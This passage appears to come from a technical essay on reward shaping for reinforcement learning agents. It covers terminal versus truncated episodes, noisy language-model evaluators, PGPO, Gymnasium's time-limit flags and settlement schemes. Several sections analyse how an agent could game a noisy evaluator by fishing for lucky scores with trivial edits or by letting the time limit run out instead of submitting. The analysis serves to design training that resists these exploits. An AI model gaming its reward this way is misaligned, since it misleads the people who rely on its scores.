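An agent can't collect any reward after a termination, so if it expects positive reward from continuing, the ending itself is a penalty of γV(s_T). In this experiment, that penalty outweighed the incentive to stay close to the original policy. Pronovost and colleagues therefore treat a supervisor's stop as a truncation. The critic's target changes from −e to −e + γV(s'), where e is 1 if the supervisor intervened and 0 otherwise. With truncation and the normal penalty, their method landed successfully in 99% of test episodes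 under its standard settings.

The same mistake can make a cut-off attractive when the expected value is negative. An agent that loses reward on every step would learn to get itself stopped. Shaping can create negative values even in a task with only positive rewards. If a draft has a potential of 0.80 but continuing from it is worth only 0.60, its shaped value is −0.20. A learner that keeps the potential but doesn't bootstrap replaces −0.20 with zero, so the agent gains by being cut off. The gain may be small with an accurate evaluator, but if the evaluator overrates certain drafts, the agent benefits from running out of time on them.

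### The random error that remains

With a noisy evaluator, even the correct treatment of a training limit leaves something behind. On the last step, the agent receives γ times a draw, γ(Φ(s_T) + b(s_T) + ε_T). The critic has learned from many visits to similar states, over which the random error averages zero, so its estimate is V − Φ − b. Adding γ times this estimate cancels the potential and the predictable error but not the random error. With d for the score that the program subtracts on leaving s, the target is

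r + γV(s_T) + γε_T − d.

Bootstrapping thus removes the kind of error that zeroing the potential is meant to remove, but only on average. If ε_T has a standard deviation of 0.05, the target still has an extra error of nearly that size. A critic that took the received draw as an input could subtract it exactly.

If the agent cannot influence the draw it holds when time runs out, this error is ordinary noise. It becomes worth exploiting when the program uses shared draws and the agent knows its score, the same conditions that apply when an agent submits.

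An agent that knows when the limit will come can make trivial edits until it gets a high score, then use its remaining turns on actions that don't change the text, such as rereading a source. If the program stores scores by text, the unchanged report keeps its lucky score until the cut-off. If the evaluator rescores the text every turn, this strategy fails because the last score is a new draw that the agent can't choose.

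The gain depends on how many edits are still possible. In the earlier search problem, errors are spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3, and each edit carries a penalty of 0.01. If the current score is correct and there is no discounting, a single remaining edit isn't worth its penalty. The best strategy gains 0.06 on average with two edits left, 0.10 with three and 0.17 with ten, compared with 0.19 when edits are unlimited. With discounting at γ = 0.99, holding a score for twenty turns reduces the value of a lucky error by 18%, so the agent does better to begin its search fairly late.

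The agent can also run out its budget on purpose. Suppose submitting ends the episode with a potential of zero, while the time limit keeps the potential and bootstraps. Each rule is correct for its own kind of ending, but the agent can choose between the two. Suppose its report's value and true potential are both 0.60, and a lucky error of 0.245 has raised the score to 0.845. On the last turn, the agent can submit for a reward of 0.60 or do nothing. If it does nothing, it gets credit from the critic's estimate for the 0.60 it could still earn by submitting and also keeps the lucky error, for a total of 0.99 × (0.60 + 0.245), or about 0.84. Both choices subtract the same stored score, so doing nothing is better by 0.24, and the agent never submits the report.

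This can't go on in every episode unless the critic's estimates stay wrong. The critic has learned to value the draft at 0.60 because the agent submits similar drafts at other times. If the agent always waited for the limit instead, it would stop earning the task reward, and each new target would contain only 0.99 times the critic's previous estimate of V. The estimate would fall until submitting had the higher estimated value again. Without discounting, nothing would lower the estimate.

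When a time limit exists only for training, the usual advice is to leave the time out of the agent's observations, which also makes this kind of timing harder. But a language-model agent can often count its turns in the conversation, and a fixed limit is easy to learn from experience. A limit that varied randomly between episodes would be harder to exploit, though an agent with a lucky score could still wait in case the episode is cut off.

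### Training without a critic

GRPO and similar methods have no critic, so when a time limit that only serves training cuts off an episode, they have no value estimate to bootstrap from and no direct way to count the rewards that would have followed. If the limit is part of the task, they still need to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues note that methods of this type, which learn from complete returns, do avoid one fault of the standard agent in their grid, which assigned value to cells too far from a goal to reach it in time.

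The simplest choice is to treat every time limit as part of the task and set the last potential to zero. The return then contains no leftover potential and no final random error. However, an agent cut off while doing well gets no credit for what it would have done next.

Keeping the last potential looks like partial credit, and for a training limit it can be a reasonable substitute for bootstrapping. It replaces γV(s_T) in the correct target with γΦ(s_T), so the evaluator's score stands in for the critic's estimate. If the scores predicted future reward perfectly, the target would still be correct. In practice, the return retains both kinds of evaluator error and any difference between promise and actual reward. On a hard task where the agent has a 10% chance of earning a reward of 1 by submitting, a report that scores 0.60 would be worth 0.594 at the time limit but only 0.10 if submitted.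 The agent would learn to keep its work open until the limit, even without lucky scores.

*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses potentials in this setting. It trains language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Episodes last at most 50 steps in ALFWorld and 30 in WebShop. A successful run earns 10 and a failed run 0, apart from small penalties for invalid actions.

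The potentials come from the runs themselves, not from an evaluator. The agent attempts each task eight times, and a state's potential is the average discounted return over all visits to it in those runs. Two visits count as the same state if the environment showed the agent the same text. An action gets credit for the next state's potential minus the current state's. A useful action in a failed run can therefore earn credit if it led to a state from which other runs succeeded.

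On the last step there is no next state, so Zheng and colleagues use the final reward in its place:

γ · (final reward) − Φ(s).

With Zheng and colleagues' default of γ = 1, the differences over a whole run add up to the final reward minus the starting potential. The method in effect sets the last potential to zero without bootstrapping, which is right when the time limit is part of the task. This sum holds only for the raw differences, which they then standardise among visits to the same state, weight more heavily on tasks that the agent often fails, and add to a second signal. They state that the result is a training signal without the invariance guarantee of a shaping reward.

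PGPO has no separate rule for runs that reach the step limit. Such a run has a final reward of 0, so its last action receives −Φ(s) whatever it achieved. An action that takes the agent from a state with an average return of 6 to one with an average of 8 would get a credit of 2 in the middle of a run, but it gets −6 at the limit. The potentials also pool early and late visits to a state, although the agent has far better prospects in front of a closed cabinet at step 5 than at step 50. The agent's prompt contains the number of steps taken but not the limit.

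Despite these faults, PGPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 93.0% of ALFWorld tasks of the kinds seen in training, compared with 90.2% for GiGPO, the method it builds on. The faults do limited damage because few actions fall on the last step of a run.

Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that the treatment of failed endings can matter a great deal. When they changed GiGPO's reward for failure from 0 to −10, its success rate fell from 90.2% to 50.5%. This may be partly because GiGPO compares visits to the same state at any time in a run. Returns shrink by 5% per step of delay, so in a failed 50-step run the first action gets a return of about −0.8 and the last gets −10. Later visits to a state would therefore look much worse than earlier ones just because they came near the limit. Zheng and colleagues don't test this explanation.

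#### Leaving out, resuming or extending a run

Some programs exclude truncated runs from training. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* describes a GRPO trainer setting, off by default, that removes truncated outputs from the loss. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), on agents that search for information, ignores all of a run's tokens in the update if the run failed to give an answer only because it reached the token or turn limit. It still counts that run's reward when comparing the runs in the group.

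Excluding these runs removes the direct reward for using up the budget, because no update makes a truncated run more likely. A leftover potential can still affect the other runs. If one run in a group of eight keeps a potential of 0.60 and still counts in the comparison, the group's average rises by 0.075 and the other seven score slightly worse against it. A truncated run also doesn't receive the negative update that an ordinary failure would, so an agent with a poor draft could drift towards using up its budget.

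Excluding truncated outputs can also leave too little to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, describes a run in which many good outputs reached the length limit. Removing them discarded most of the batch. Too few attempts remained in each group to differ in reward, so the learning signal vanished and the reward stopped improving. Nothing in the loss indicated why. The remedy was to raise the limit so that good outputs could finish.

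*TAILROLL* (2026) lists several systems that instead pause a run and resume it at a later training step, to avoid waiting for the slowest runs. Shaping doesn't need to treat a pause as the end of an episode. The program only has to save the evaluator's last score and subtract it when the run resumes, and the random error cancels as usual. If the evaluator scores the state again after the pause, the new score has a separate random error, and the two errors don't cancel.

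The program can also let runs continue past the limit. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, needed complete returns to give a critic its first training, so they ran episodes beyond the nominal limit T until the missing rewards no longer mattered. If no reward is larger than r_max in size and the error should be at most τ, the extended limit is

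T + ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max) / ln γ, rounded up.

With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, this takes 917 extra steps. If the only concern is a leftover potential of at most 1, then 459 steps are enough. This is practical for robots in a simulator, but usually not for an agent that calls a large language model on every step.

### Terminated, truncated and reset

For years, Gym, a widely used library for reinforcement learning, made the distinction between termination and truncation easy to miss. Its environments returned a single flag, `done`, when an episode ended for any reason. A separate dictionary recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but many programs never read it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the four tutorials Google ranked highest for a common algorithm in July 2022 handled time limits correctly.

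Since version 0.26, Gym and its successor Gymnasium have returned two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`. The developers deliberately broke old programs. They rejected designs that would have let existing code run unchanged, because users would then have had no reason to correct it. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the corrected value target, which bootstraps unless `terminated` is true. With shaping, the same flag should control the potential. Let e be 1 if `terminated` is true and 0 otherwise:

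shaping reward = γ(1 − e)Φ(s') − Φ(s)

target = task reward + shaping reward + γ(1 − e)V'(s').

Both flags can be true at once, for instance when the agent reaches the goal on its last permitted step. The formulas then correctly treat the step as a termination.

Errors can arise when the learning algorithm and the shaping code use different flags. A designer may update the learning algorithm to use `terminated` while the shaping code still sets the potential to zero whenever an episode is done. At a time limit, the program then bootstraps with a zero potential, and the target is too low by γΦ(s_T). If the flags are swapped, the program keeps the potential but doesn't bootstrap. A program without a critic should normally set the last potential to zero when any flag is true.

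Gymnasium's standard time-limit wrapper, a piece of code placed around an environment, reports every limit as a truncation, so the flags don't show whether the limit is part of the task. If it is, the designer has to change the truncation to a termination and add the time to the observations, which another Gymnasium wrapper can do. Farama's documentation also gives a robot leaving its permitted area as an example of truncation. An agent can cause that ending at any time. If the program keeps the potential and bootstraps there, a robot with a lucky score can keep it by crossing the boundary, without waiting for a time limit.

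Another error occurs between episodes. With shared draws, shaping code can keep the latest score in a variable until the next step. When a new episode begins, the program has to replace this score with the potential of the new starting state. Otherwise, the first step subtracts the last score of the old episode. If one report ended at 0.85 and the next starts at 0.50, the agent's first reward on the new report is 0.35 too low.

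Over all of training, the kept potentials cancel out, because each episode subtracts what the previous one kept. But the learner evaluates each episode separately, so an agent that stopped on a high score still benefits from it, and the subtraction falls on actions that had nothing to do with that score. The new episode can't influence the amount subtracted, so its best policy stays the same, but its returns become noisier. In group-based training, eight attempts at one task could each start with a different amount subtracted. If the program also bootstraps at a time limit, it subtracts the last potential twice, once on average through the critic and once in the next episode. Bahrpeyma's conditions for episodic tasks rule this out, since they apply at every episode boundary.

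A related bug affects programs that restart an environment automatically and return the first state of the new episode in place of the last state of the old one. At a time limit, the learner then uses the new starting state for both the potential and the bootstrap. The new state's potential cancels out, and the target becomes r + γV(new start) − Φ(s), which credits the last action with the value of a fresh start. An agent whose draft has gone badly wrong therefore gets more credit for letting the time run out than for repairing the draft. Pardo and colleagues' method avoids this because the agent never experiences a transition from one episode to the next.

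## Setting the potential to zero at the end, and what it costs

When an ending is part of the task, the usual fix is the zero-terminal rule, which sets the potential to zero at the state where the episode stops. Grześ applies the rule to each run separately, so a state has zero potential in a run that stops there but keeps its ordinary potential in any run that passes through it. The designer therefore doesn't need a list of terminal states, which would be impossible to write for an agent that can submit any draft. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the result as a time-dependent potential that has its ordinary value at every step except the last, which can come at a different time in each episode.

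The shaping reward for the last step is then −Φ(s), where s is the state the agent leaves, and the episode's shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s_0). When an agent submits a report, the program has to subtract the score of the last version. If it gives no shaping reward on submission, it uses the fix that Grześ withdrew in 2017.

### What happens to a lucky score

In the report-writing example, the agent's revision earned a shaping reward of 0.173 because the evaluator scored it 0.68 when its true potential was 0.60. Submitting on the next step now gives a shaping reward of −0.68, or −0.673 after discounting. Together, 0.173 and −0.673 add up to −0.50, the negative of the starting potential. With a correct score, the two rewards would have been 0.094 and, after discounting, −0.594, which also add up to −0.50. With shared draws, submitting therefore cancels both the random error of 0.05 and the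 predictable error of 0.03.

The rule also removes the incentive to search for lucky scores. Without the rule, an agent with a finished report could gain 0.19 on average by making trivial edits until the evaluator overrated it. Under the rule, once the agent holds a score d, its remaining shaping rewards total −d whatever it does next, so making N trivial edits before submitting lowers the return by 0.01N. The old strategy of about 5.5 edits would now lose 0.055. With γ = 0.99, each edit also delays a task reward of 0.60, which lowers the return by another 0.006.

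The agent also gains nothing by editing to escape a score that is too low. A real revision is now worth what it adds to the task reward, minus its penalty. The agent therefore makes the revision that raised quality by 0.08 for a penalty of 0.02, which is worth 0.06, but submits without the one that raised quality by 0.02 for a penalty of 0.03, which is worth −0.01.

Only the evaluator's error on the starting state remains in the return. With σ = 0.05 and no discounting, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 0.07 to 0.05. If several runs start from the same state and use the same stored score for it, they share this error, and it cancels when the learner compares them.

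With fresh draws, submitting subtracts a new score for the same version, so it cancels a lucky score only on average. Most of the noise remains, and over T steps without discounting, its variance falls only from 2Tσ² to (2T − 1)σ². The rule does stop an agent from gaining by looking at the leaving score in advance, because every action now subtracts that score, including submitting.

An agent can still profit if the two calls have different predictable errors. Suppose one prompt presents a version as the new draft and the other presents it as the old one, and the evaluator scores new drafts 0.02 higher. Each trivial edit then earns 0.02 and incurs a penalty of 0.01, and setting the final potential to zero doesn't remove the profit. This could easily happen, because one of the two vision-language models in Müller and Kudenko's tests usually preferred whichever image came second. Shared draws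 avoid the problem because each version is scored once and that score is used in both places.

Bahrpeyma points out that a learned potential does not automatically become zero when an episode ends, so the program has to set it to zero. In Müller and Kudenko's network, for example, comparisons determine the differences between ratings but not their overall level, and the function σ turns every rating into a number above zero. An image of a finished task should get one of the highest ratings, so Müller and Kudenko override the network's output with zero at terminal states. Their experiments don't test this protection against lucky endings, because every episode ran for a fixed 280 or 500 steps and the agent could not end it earlier.

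### A large reward or charge on the last step

The rule preserves the ranking of policies by total return, but it can make the last step's reward very high or very low. With positive potentials, shaping subtracts a large amount when the agent finishes, even if it succeeds. Submitting the overrated draft gives a task reward of 0.60 and a shaping reward of −0.68, for a total of −0.08. With γ = 0.99, another trivial edit that leaves the score at 0.68 gives −0.017, including the penalty. Editing therefore has the higher immediate reward. Submitting is still the right choice, because the agent would otherwise lose the 0.68 later, but the critic has to learn this first.

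*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Müller and Kudenko, derives limits on the potential from this effect. If the goal gives a reward of 1, all other rewards are zero and the value estimates start at zero, the potential should stay between 0 and 1. If it rises above 1 just before the goal, the agent's first success gives a negative shaped reward, which lowers the estimated value of the successful action. If it falls below 0, failed endings give a positive shaped reward. The factor of 0.9 in their later method leaves a shaped reward of at least 0.1 for reaching the goal. In the report example, the task reward is the report's quality, so submitting a draft that the evaluator overrates gives a negative shaped reward.

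When potentials are negative, setting the potential to zero at the end gives the agent a bonus for any ending, including a fatal one. *Reward Machines* (2020) gives the example of an agent that must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without breaking any decorations. A reward machine is a small diagram of a task's stages, with rewards attached to the moves between them. The paper treats this diagram as a simplified planning problem, solves it, and uses the negative of each stage's value as the potential. With γ = 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before the agent has the coffee and −1 afterwards.

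Breaking a decoration ends the episode, so it gives the agent 0.9 or 1.0. Delivering the coffee gives 2.0 on the last step, 1 from the task and 1 from shaping. But an agent that has never delivered the coffee has only received the bonus for breaking things. The designer can't remove this bonus by giving bad endings a lower potential, because policy invariance requires all endings to have the same potential.

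### Stepping into lava

Nodirjon Khabibullaev and Rajat Dandekar measured this effect in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. Their agent crosses a 9 × 9 grid in MiniGrid, a collection of small navigation tasks, from one corner to the opposite one. In one task, a wall with a single gap blocks the way. In the other, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with a reward of zero. The map changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch of the map. They trained agents with PPO, using ten runs of 3 million steps for each combination of reward, task and view that they tested, for a total of 160 runs.

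The comparison is between two potentials, each equal to −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. The Euclidean potential is −d/D, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal and D is its value at the start. The shortest-path potential is −b/B, where b is the length of the shortest route to the goal around walls and lava and B is its value at the start.

Halfway to the goal, the Euclidean potential is −0.5, so a step into lava gives a shaping reward of +0.5. The best step towards the goal shortens the distance by one cell out of about 8.5, which gives about +0.12. Over a whole episode this advantage disappears, because the discounted shaping rewards total 1 whether the agent reaches the goal or dies. But PPO learns from single steps and short sums of rewards, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted more deaths early in training.

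The results on the lava task were:

| Shaping | View | Episodes ending in lava, first 500,000 steps | Average success during training | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 × 7 | 22.5% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Euclidean | 7 × 7 | 53.3% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Euclidean, lowered next to lava | 7 × 7 | 56.3% | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Shortest path | 7 × 7 | 28.9% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Bonus for progress, never subtracted | 7 × 7 | 7.7% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
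| None | 5 × 5 | 18.7% | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Euclidean | 5 × 5 | 58.2% | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Shortest path | 5 × 5 | 43.0% | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Early in training, agents died more than twice as often with the Euclidean potential as without shaping. The bonus for dying is probably not the only reason, because the shortest-path potential gives a similar bonus but raised the death rate only from 22.5% to 28.9% with the larger view. The Euclidean potential also draws the agent straight towards the lava, while the shortest path leads through the gap. No runs kept the ordinary potential at lava cells, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

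Dying early didn't prevent agents from learning. With the smaller view, shortest-path agents died more than twice as often as unshaped agents but learned much faster. The main difficulty was finding the gap. In unshaped runs with the larger view, most failures after the first 100,000 steps were timeouts, and in 88% of those timeouts the agent hadn't crossed the lava line. Deaths do no damage in a simulator, but the same training would be expensive on a physical robot.

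The shortest-path potential outperformed the Euclidean one with both view sizes. Its advantage over no shaping was clear with the smaller view (p = 0.007) but borderline with the larger one (p = 0.0499). Khabibullaev and Dandekar found no detectable difference between the Euclidean potential and no shaping, and no evidence that shaping helps more when the agent sees less.

They also tried to warn the agent by lowering the Euclidean potential by about 0.12 in cells next to lava, but this did not measurably improve learning. The zero-terminal rule works against the warning because the agent loses the 0.12 when it approaches the lava and gets it back when it steps in. The bonus for dying halfway to the goal therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.62.

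Never subtracting anything was worse. In 20 runs across the two tasks, agents received a bonus for each step that brought them closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. None of them learned. Moving back and forth between two cells takes six actions, including turns, and can earn a discounted total of about 2.0, more than the task reward for reaching the goal. These agents had the lowest death rate because they spent their episodes going in loops.

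### Adding a constant to the potential

In an endless task, adding a constant c to every potential lowers each step's shaping reward by c(1 − γ), so every action looks worse by the same small amount. When episodes end and terminal states stay at zero, the last step is different:

- ordinary step: F − c(1 − γ)
- last step: F − c

The discounted total still falls by c in every episode, whatever its length:

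c(1 − γ)(1 + γ + ⋯ + γ^(T−2)) + γ^(T−1)c = c.

So the constant still doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it does affect learning. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, an ordinary step loses 0.01 and the last step loses 1. The designer could avoid this jump by raising the terminal potential to c as well, but that would leave γ^T c in the return, and the agent would again gain by ending the episode earlier or later than it should.

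Khabibullaev and Dandekar added a constant of 1 to the potential to try to prevent the looping that had ruined three of ten shortest-path runs on the wall task with the smaller view. This turned the small bonus on every step into a penalty, but it also cancelled most of the reward for success. The shortest path is 12 cells long, so the shaping reward for stepping into the goal fell from 1/12 to −11/12. A successful run of 20 steps earns a task reward of 0.94, so the total reward on the last step is only about 0.03.

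The shifted potential did not stop the looping, and the cause of the loops remains unknown. Two of ten runs still never learned. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten succeeded in fewer than 5% of training episodes, compared with three of ten before the shift. Average success during training was 0.61, compared with 0.65 with the original potential and 0.94 without shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar designed this test after seeing the first results, and ten runs are too few to show whether the shift helped or hurt.

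Adding a constant to the non-terminal potentials can also help. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* uses one to cancel a task reward that is the same on every step. Suppose the task reward is −1 on every step, γ is 0.95 and the value estimates start at zero. Lowering all non-terminal potentials by 20 adds 1 to every ordinary step, which cancels the task reward and leaves only the guidance from the potential. It also adds 20 to the last step, wherever the episode ends.

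On a grid task with these rewards, runs with the best constant either learned very quickly or not at all within the training budget. The program treated its 250-step limit as an ending, so the agent also received the bonus of 20 in whatever state it was in when time ran out. Some agents kept returning to a state where an earlier episode had been cut off. When only the goal gave a reward, the right constant was much smaller and the agents learned reliably.

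Two further tests used DQN, an algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate Q-values. In Cart Pole, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that it keeps a pole upright, and the episode ends if the pole drops. Every constant that raised the rewards of ordinary steps kept performance close to zero. In Mountain Car, each step gives a reward of -1 until a car gets out of a valley, and raising the ordinary rewards by 1 produced the best policies.

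The last-step bonus is a likely explanation. With γ = 0.99, raising ordinary rewards by 1 adds 100 to the last step's reward. This bonus rewards dropping the pole in Cart Pole, where an early ending means failure, and reaching the goal in Mountain Car, where an early ending means success. But the constant also changes the rewards of ordinary steps, so the comparison doesn't prove that the last step caused the difference.

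A designer who uses a language model makes the same choice when picking a scale. The model could rate progress from 0 to 1, or it could rate remaining work from −1 to 0, which is the progress score minus 1. On the progress scale, submitting the overrated draft gives −0.08 on the last step, and submitting a worthless draft scored 0.05 gives −0.05. On the remaining-work scale, the same submissions give 0.92 and 0.95. Early in training, an agent on the progress scale may therefore learn to avoid submitting, while an agent on the remaining-work scale may learn to submit worthless drafts at once. Only the critic's estimates of later rewards can correct either mistake.

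### The argument for keeping the last potential

Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, object that setting the terminal potential to zero removes too much guidance when rewards are sparse. If the agent earns a reward only at the goal, every failed run from the same start has the same return, −Φ(s_0), whether it stopped one step from the goal or never moved. The agent therefore can't tell from its returns which run came closer to succeeding.

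They therefore keep the potential at endings on purpose. They solve a simplified version of the task in which each room of a building is a single state, then use each room's value as the potential for every position in it. In a grid with eight rooms, an agent that kept the final potential learned noticeably faster than one with the same potential set to zero at the end.

The objection is strongest for methods without a critic. A learner that bootstraps still receives shaping rewards during a failed run and can learn from them, though by Wiewiora's result, their effect on a simple learner is the same as that of initial value estimates, which fade with experience. GRPO with one return per run gets no guidance from shaping. Without discounting, shaping under the zero-terminal rule subtracts the same Φ(s_0) from the return of each run in a group, and comparing the runs cancels it.

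Crediting each action only with the rewards that follow it doesn't help. From any step of a failed run, the remaining shaping rewards total −Φ(s_t), where s_t is the state before the action. If one failed run has a potential of 0.60 at its tenth turn and another has 0.20, the better run gets the lower return from there. The difference doesn't depend on the action taken on that turn, so over many runs it favours no action and only adds noise.

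*Tev* keeps the last potential so that even failed runs receive different rewards. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, all eight runs in a GRPO group fail 66% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, this rises to 92%. With rewards only for success, the agent learns nothing from these groups. *Tev* therefore gives each run a reward of 0.25 times its final potential, plus 1 if it passes.

In a comparison using a 9-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on 18 difficult computing and mathematics tasks to 0.29. Training on success alone left it at 0.25, the same as before training. The model solved only two tasks at least once in five attempts, up from one, so this is weak evidence for a large benefit. Under the changed objective, a policy that makes more progress can rank above one that succeeds more often, but only if their success rates differ by less than 25 percentage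 points.

### Protecting the original task with a second learner

*Tev* accepts the changed objective, but Cipollone and colleagues recover the original one by training two learners on the same states and actions. One learner chooses the actions and receives the task reward plus shaping, including the final potential. The other receives only the task reward, and the designer keeps its policy when training ends.

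They prove that the second learner converges to the best policy for the original task if the algorithm is off-policy and the explorer gives every action some chance in every state. An off-policy algorithm can learn about the best policy from actions that another policy chose. The learner can converge even when the potential is badly wrong. When they added passages to the simplified map that didn't exist in the real one, the learner took longer but still reached the desired policy.

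The proof still holds with a noisy evaluator, because the evaluator's scores never enter the second learner's rewards. Any extra reward the explorer gets by keeping lucky scores therefore doesn't reach the second learner. But the explorer's behaviour still determines what data the second learner gets. If the explorer learns to make trivial edits and submit weak reports after lucky scores, the second learner gets plenty of evidence about weak reports and very little about good ones.

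The guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited experience, which may be far beyond any practical training run. If a good report takes ten particular revisions in a row, and the explorer chooses each with probability 0.05, it would write a good report about once in ten trillion runs. If the explorer can't find out its score before it submits, it can't choose to submit when random error has raised that score, so the method should degrade much less. Predictable error would still attract the explorer to overrated endings.

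Cipollone and colleagues did not test either problem with a noisy evaluator. Their potentials were fixed functions of the state, so the false passages caused predictable error but no random error. In the room experiments, episodes ended at the goal or at a time limit, so the agent could not submit wherever it liked. Applying the method to language models would also require a training algorithm other than PPO or GRPO, which learn mainly from the current policy's own actions and so don't meet the off-policy condition.

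*Tev* has no second learner to protect the task, but its scores are exact and deterministic, so the agent has no random errors to gain from. If a language-model judge replaced this scorer, the factor of 0.25 would reduce the reward for a lucky score. In the earlier search for lucky scores, errors would reach 0.075 instead of 0.3, and the best strategy would gain about 0.02 instead of 0.19. But when every run in a group fails and only the final scores differ, GRPO divides by their spread, which cancels the factor. A lucky score then counts as much as it would without the factor. These are the groups for which *Tev* keeps the last potential.

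## Repaying the shaping reward, reusing draws and other fixes

The zero-terminal rule cancels the last score, but with fresh draws, the noise from earlier states stays in the return. A program can remove that noise too by recording every shaping reward it adds and subtracting their total at the end of the episode.

### Settlement

Forbes and Roberts (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Intrinsic Motivation (Student Abstract)*, proposed this settlement for exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states and need not come from any potential. Let F_n be the shaping reward actually paid at step n. On the last step, N, the program replaces the usual shaping reward with

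−Σ γ^(n−N) F_n, summing over n = 0, …, N − 1.

The last step has weight γ^N in the return, so the settlement contributes −Σ γ^n F_n. This cancels the +Σ γ^n F_n from the earlier shaping rewards, so the discounted shaping total is zero in every episode.

This holds for any shaping rewards, however noisy, with shared or fresh draws. It holds even if the evaluator scores new drafts higher than old ones, a bias that let an agent gain reward from trivial edits under the zero-terminal rule. In the report-writing example, the overrated revision earned 0.173. Submitting on the next step now deducts 0.173/0.99, or 0.175, which is 0.173 after discounting. With a correct score, the agent would have earned 0.094 and lost the same discounted amount on submission, so the lucky score doesn't change its return.

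The negative power of γ increases the repayment with each step to offset discounting. Without it, an agent could gain by delaying the repayment, since 0.173 repaid a hundred steps later would count for only 0.063. An agent that never finishes the episode still avoids the repayment, so a task without a natural end needs a time limit.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, prove that settlement also leaves the best action unchanged in the middle of an episode. From step t onwards, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −B_t, where

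B_t = Σ γ^(n−t) F_n, summing over n = 0, …, t − 1,

is the balance the agent owes. The next action can't change B_t, because it consists of payments already made. The proof assumes that no shaping reward depends on later actions. An evaluator that scored early drafts only after reading the finished report would break this assumption.

Two runs can reach the same draft with different balances, and the draft's shaped value is V(s) − B_t. A critic that receives only the draft therefore gets targets that vary with a balance it can't observe. The program should also give the critic the balance, which becomes (B_t + F_t)/γ after each step. Bahrpeyma warns that proving invariance for a state enlarged with such history does not prove invariance for the original task. For whole episodes, settlement avoids this problem because the shaping total is zero whatever the policy does and whether or not it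 observes the balance.

At a training time limit, the program can either settle the balance B and bootstrap from the task value V, or skip the settlement and bootstrap from V − B. Either method gives the correct target, but settling and also bootstrapping from V − B would subtract the balance twice.

### The size of the last charge

The correction at the end of an episode can be large in long episodes because it has to compensate for discounting. With γ = 0.99 and 324 steps, the time limit in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, the program subtracts the first shaping reward multiplied by 1/0.99^324, or about 26. With fresh draws and σ = 0.05, the correction then has a standard deviation of about 13, although the task reward is at most 1. After 50 steps, the standard deviation is 0.66. This noise cancels earlier noise in the full return, but a learner that updates from single steps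 receives a very large random reward at the end.

With shared draws, most of the balance cancels by itself and the settlement is

−d_N + d_0/γ^N,

where d_0 is the score of the starting state and d_N the score of the state the agent leaves on the last step. This is the zero-terminal charge plus a refund of the starting score with interest. The refund doesn't affect which policy is best, but with a starting score of 0.50 it would add 13 to the last reward at step 324. The zero-terminal rule is therefore the simpler choice for shared draws. Settlement is more useful when the payments would not otherwise cancel.

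Subtracting the accumulated shaping reward at the end of an episode can also mislead the agent when most shaping rewards are positive. The agent may learn that late states are bad and early ones good. Forbes and colleagues therefore subtract the running average of past shaping rewards from each new one, then subtract the total of these adjusted rewards at the end.

### Repaying sooner

In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the same research group extends settlement to generalized reward matching, which can repay a reward at any later step. Let m(t, i) be the share of the payment from step i that the program takes back at step t. The shaping reward at step t becomes

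F_t − Σ γ^(i−t) m(t, i) F_i, summing over i = 0, …, t.

The shares for each payment must add up to 1, and the program can't take anything back before it has paid it.

A simple version subtracts each shaping reward D steps after giving it, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner, and scales up the amount subtracted to offset discounting. With D = 10 and γ = 0.99, the scaling adds at most 11%, and the critic needs only the last ten shaping rewards as extra input. With D = 1, if the program adds γ times the draw when the agent arrives in a state and subtracts the draw on the next step, the shaping reward is γd' − d on ordinary steps and −d on the last one. This is ordinary shaping with shared draws and the zero-terminal rule, except that the starting score is never subtracted.

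The paper slightly overstates its result when it says that reward matching covers every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies. Matching always gives a total of zero, whereas the zero-terminal rule gives −Φ(s_0). The proof assumes that the program never cancels a whole shaping reward on the same step it gives it, but after the last step there is no later step on which to cancel it. The gap is harmless because no action can change Φ(s_0).

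The experiments used DoorKey, a small grid where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The only task reward is for reaching the goal. An exploration bonus pays more for positions that the agent has visited less often in the episode. These are the results for the setting where the bonus most often made delay worthwhile, with γ = 0.995:

| Treatment of the bonus | Steps until the agent reliably reached the goal | Average episode length afterwards |
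|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Never | 634.8 |
| Never repaid | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | Never | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| Repaid after 1 step, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

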